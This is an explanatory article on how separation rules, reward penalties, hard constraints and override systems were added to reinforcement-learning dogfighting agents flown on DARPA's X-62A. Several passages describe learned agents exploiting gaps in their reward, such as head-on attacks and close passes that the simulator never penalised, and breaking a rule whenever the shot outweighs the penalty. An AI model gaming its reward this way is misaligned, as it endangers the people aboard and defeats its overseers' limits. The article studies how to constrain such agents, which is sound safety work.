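Developers can add a separation rule to a learned agent by subtracting reward when the agent comes too close, restricting the control inputs it may use, or letting a separate safety system or a human pilot take over. DARPA's contractors needed such rules once the dogfighting agents moved from the simulator to a real F-16, where a pass at 100 feet could have killed the people in both aircraft.

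### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose, using invented figures, that head-on attacks win 80% of fights and patient manoeuvring for position wins 60%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, giving up the head-on attack lowers the agent's average score by 0.20 per fight. If the expected penalty for attacking head-on is less than 0.20, the agent still scores higher by doing it, so the penalty slightly lowers its score without changing its behaviour.

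The expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it. If only half of the head-on attacks break the separation rule, the penalty for each violation has to exceed 0.40. If the developers score a loss as −1 instead of 0, the gap between the two tactics doubles, and so does the penalty needed to close it.

Discounting also weakens the penalty. In a head-on pass at 450 knots each, the gun starts to do damage about 1.65 seconds before the aircraft are 500 feet apart. Under the discount that Lockheed Martin used for its shooters, a penalty that far in the future would count for only about 44% of its full value, while the first hits would count almost in full.

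A very large penalty can instead teach an agent to avoid its opponent altogether, because early in training the agent breaks the rule by accident however it approaches. Developers have to find a workable size by trial, and may have to change it as opponents improve and the head-on attack becomes more or less rewarding. Even then, the agent will break the rule in any fight where the shot is worth more than the penalty.

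### Why a limit has to act early

A hard constraint removes this trade-off by blocking forbidden inputs, however much the agent would gain from them. But in a head-on pass, a block that acts only at 500 feet comes too late for the aircraft to turn away.

Take two F-16s on an exact collision course at 450 knots each, closing at 1,519 feet per second. One holds its course. The other turns away at 8 g, a little below the F-16's limit, which accelerates it sideways at about 257 feet per second squared. The time it needs to move 500 feet to the side is:

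√(2 × 500 / 257) ≈ 2.0 seconds

In that time the aircraft close by about 3,000 feet, so the agent has to turn away just as its opponent comes into gun range. If both turn away in opposite directions, each has to move only 250 feet, which takes 1.4 seconds. They can therefore wait until they are about 2,100 feet apart, when even an opponent with perfect aim would have dealt only about 0.10 damage.

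These figures assume that the aircraft reach 8 g instantly and keep closing at a constant speed. Tracing the curved paths exactly changes the distances by less than 100 feet. The time needed to start the turn matters more, since a real aircraft first has to roll and build up g. If that takes half a second, it adds about 760 feet to the distance required. Two aircraft that both turn away then have to start when they are nearly 2,900 feet apart, when the gun has done almost no damage.

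The constraint also depends on predicting what the opponent will do. If both aircraft swerve towards the same side, the gap between them does not open. Human pilots avoid this by each keeping to the right. A rule for agents would need a similar convention. It would also have to apply to both agents, because otherwise one could leave the turning to its opponent and keep shooting.

Blocking inputs can also fail because aircraft do not respond exactly as commanded. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested safety software on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has modified to carry experimental flight controls. They capped the g that the software could command, but the measured g slightly exceeded the cap because the real controls behaved in a more complicated way than the software's model. They suggest setting the cap a little below the true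 limit or using a better model.

### Letting something else take over

An override changes the agent's decisions only when the aircraft nears a limit. The F-16 already has one to prevent crashes into the ground. When its automatic collision avoidance system predicts such a crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues built, takes control more gradually. It continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's current state. The state counts as safe if the aircraft would stay within every limit during the manoeuvre and end it in a condition it could safely maintain. As the safety margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. A weight, λ, sets the mixture, from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full Guardrails control).

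For a separation rule, the backup manoeuvre would be a hard turn away. On the collision course described above, Guardrails would have to be in control by about 3,000 feet. A working override would therefore rule out Falco's head-on attack, just as a hard constraint would.

Singletary and colleagues ran 14 test scenarios over five flights, with a human pilot deliberately trying to break limits on altitude, g and airspace. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside its altitude and airspace limits. However, the aircraft bobbed up and down near one altitude limit as λ fluctuated, and Guardrails intervened earlier than it needed to near the altitude floor. A stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but give the pilot less control.

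These flights did not test separation from another aircraft, which the researchers leave to future work. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), applied a similar safety filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, using a model of the X-62A. Collision avoidance is harder than staying above a fixed altitude because the other aircraft moves, and in a dogfight its pilot is trying to be unpredictable.

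A human safety pilot can recognise dangers that nobody programmed for, but may be too slow in a head-on pass. At 1,519 feet per second, taking one second to notice a problem and react uses up about half of the 3,000 feet needed to turn away. Pilots can be a backstop only if the exercise keeps the aircraft much farther apart than 500 feet.

### The rules for the real flights

DARPA introduced safety limits over several years through Air Combat Evolution, the larger programme that the trials had led up to. In February 2021 its contractors' agents flew simulated two-against-one fights with missiles as well as guns. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* quotes Javorsek as saying that these fights let DARPA assess how agents handled firing restrictions meant to stop them hitting their own side. The AlphaDogfight Trials had not needed such a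 rule because each aircraft fought alone. Johns Hopkins APL, which extended the simulator for this phase, said it was adding "missiles and safety considerations".

The first flights in a full-size jet followed in December 2022. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), agents from four developers flew the X-62A against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed the programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

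In September 2023, agents flew the X-62A against a real F-16 flown by a human, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first tests of their kind. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose flight, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, which seems likely, they would have covered that distance in just over a second.

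The DARPA and Air Force announcements mention training rules but don't list them. The most specific account comes from Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021 and supplied one of the agents. Its *Autonomy for the World* gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet as examples of "knock-it-off" criteria. (Pilots call "knock it off" to stop all manoeuvring and end an exercise.) For comparison, the U.S. Air Force manual in force at the time, *AFMAN11-214* (2022), normally requires 500 feet of separation and, for unrestricted manoeuvring, 5,000 feet above the ground.

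Johns Hopkins APL built training rules and safety protocols into the software that connected the agents to the X-62A, and monitored them before flights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* also describes "safety trips" on the aircraft, which were meant to prevent collisions, dangerous manoeuvres and unauthorised weapons use. Two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent.

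Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in DARPA's video about the flights that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. Because the aircraft had independent protection on board, the teams did not have to prove that each new version of an agent was safe by itself. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the safety trips allowed a team to fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours.

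### What the agents got wrong

Hefron said that agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules about how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the developers added such rules before the live flights. This omission resembles the lack of a collision penalty in the AlphaDogfight Trials, because in both cases the simulator did not penalize something that would destroy a real aircraft.

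During early test flights, pilots told Shield AI that its agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to the distance from the opponent. The engineers added this constraint to the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

*Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall* (Easley, 2024) describes a Shield AI agent flown on the X-62A in May 2024 as a direct descendant of Heron's winner. Shield AI's mention of "more stable approaches" suggests that the pilots were worried about pursuit from behind, as Lockheed Martin's designers had been when they added their "too close" penalty. The complaint shows that an agent from this line still closed too aggressively for real flight and that its developers could correct this through training, but it does not show that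 the agent was still making head-on attacks.

A speaker in DARPA's video, quoted by The War Zone, says that "there were no violations of the training rules" during the test campaign. Kohler says the safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights. Both statements are about the flights. For the simulations, Shield AI says only that "near-zero safety violations" was a priority in preparing for and flying the tests.

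The record is encouraging, but it reflects the whole system, including safety trips meant to stop violations before they happened. The published accounts do not report how often those trips acted. The opponents also made the task easier, because a pilot who follows the same training rules and is trying to avoid a collision is much safer to fly against than an enemy. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors or non-cooperative adversaries.

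Valpiani defined success in these flights differently from the AlphaDogfight scoring rule. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), he said that trust in the programme meant "compliance with these well-codified norms" as well as achieving the fight's objectives. An agent that won every fight by flying as Falco did would have failed by that standard.

### Whether head-on gun attacks were allowed

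Officials confirm that the aircraft flew head-on engagements, but the agents may not have been allowed to shoot head-on. AFMAN11-214 limits head-on gun attacks inside 9,000 feet. It also bans head-on missile attacks inside that distance if the attacker is pointing straight at the target. If DARPA's "training rules" included this part of the manual, the agents could fly nose to nose but had to hold their fire well before they came within gun range.

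The 1,000-foot limit would have made the tactic nearly useless anyway. On the 450-knot collision course, two aircraft that both turn away at 8 g must start turning when they are about 3,000 feet apart, at the edge of the AlphaDogfight gun's range, to pass 1,000 feet from each other. If only one turns, it must start at more than 4,200 feet. The reported closest approach of 2,000 feet also fits an exercise in which nobody was pressing a head-on gun attack.

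The agents therefore very likely did not use Falco's opening attack in these flights, either because a rule banned the shot or because they had to turn away too soon. It is unclear from the public accounts which reason applied.

### "Roughly an even fight"

DARPA and the Air Force declined to say who won the 2023 dogfights, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The best public indication of how well the agents fought is a remark by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who flew in the X-62A on 2 May 2024.

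Kendall watched three versions of the agents in 10 or 12 set-ups against an F-16 pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. The aircraft manoeuvred for simulated shots with a short-range missile or a gun. "It was roughly an even fight," he said a few days later, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024). He thought the agents would have done better against a less experienced pilot.

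The safety rules may have taken away part of the agents' advantage, since Falco did most of its damage in a way these rules would have prevented. But comparing this with Falco's 5–0 win doesn't show how much, because almost everything else had changed too. The human pilot was in a real cockpit with a real view, missiles were available, and the agents were controlling a physical aircraft whose behaviour differed from the simulation. Kendall was also describing an impression from the front seat, without giving a score, and he combined three versions of the agents that may have differed in skill.

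The remark shows that learned agents could give an experienced pilot a serious fight in a real jet without relying on 100-foot passes. It is also a reason for caution about stronger claims, such as the one Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng made to The War Zone in April 2024: "we win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot". Tseng did not give the opponents or conditions. If he was counting simulated fights, both statements could be true.

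### Flights and research in 2025 and 2026

More recent flights have tested other skills, partly to close the gap between simulation and combat. Throughout 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that the agents trained in simplified simulations with randomised conditions and then flew the X-62A. Randomising the conditions makes it harder for an agent to depend on a quirk of one simulator, which Javorsek worried about after the AlphaDogfight final.

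In April 2026, an agent flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. According to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, the agent responded to live data from an onboard infrared sensor. The intercepts were not gun fights, so they do not show how accurately an agent could aim in a head-on pass with such a sensor. But they begin to move away from the perfect information that Falco's accuracy depended on.

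The Air Force Test Center says that a parallel test programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) adds that the programme also put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft. Limits that are separate from the agent are useful here because the Air Force can apply them to another company's agent without retraining it.

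Research on simulated combat has also started to include more of what the AlphaDogfight scoring rule left out, though unevenly. Greco (2026) trains agents in a simulator with actuator limits and "safety-relevant constraints", built on JSBSim, the same open-source flight model APL used. In its benchmarks for the X-62A, Shield AI counted the agent's own losses separately. The company expected the agent to score a kill in more than 90% of the fights it started with the advantage and to die in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. Shield AI also measured how smoothly the agent flew.

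However, a penalty for losses does not enforce a minimum separation, because an agent can survive a pass at 100 feet. Neither does a reward that favours attacks from behind, like the one in the 2025 paper on coordinated air combat, because an agent could still overshoot its target and pass dangerously close.
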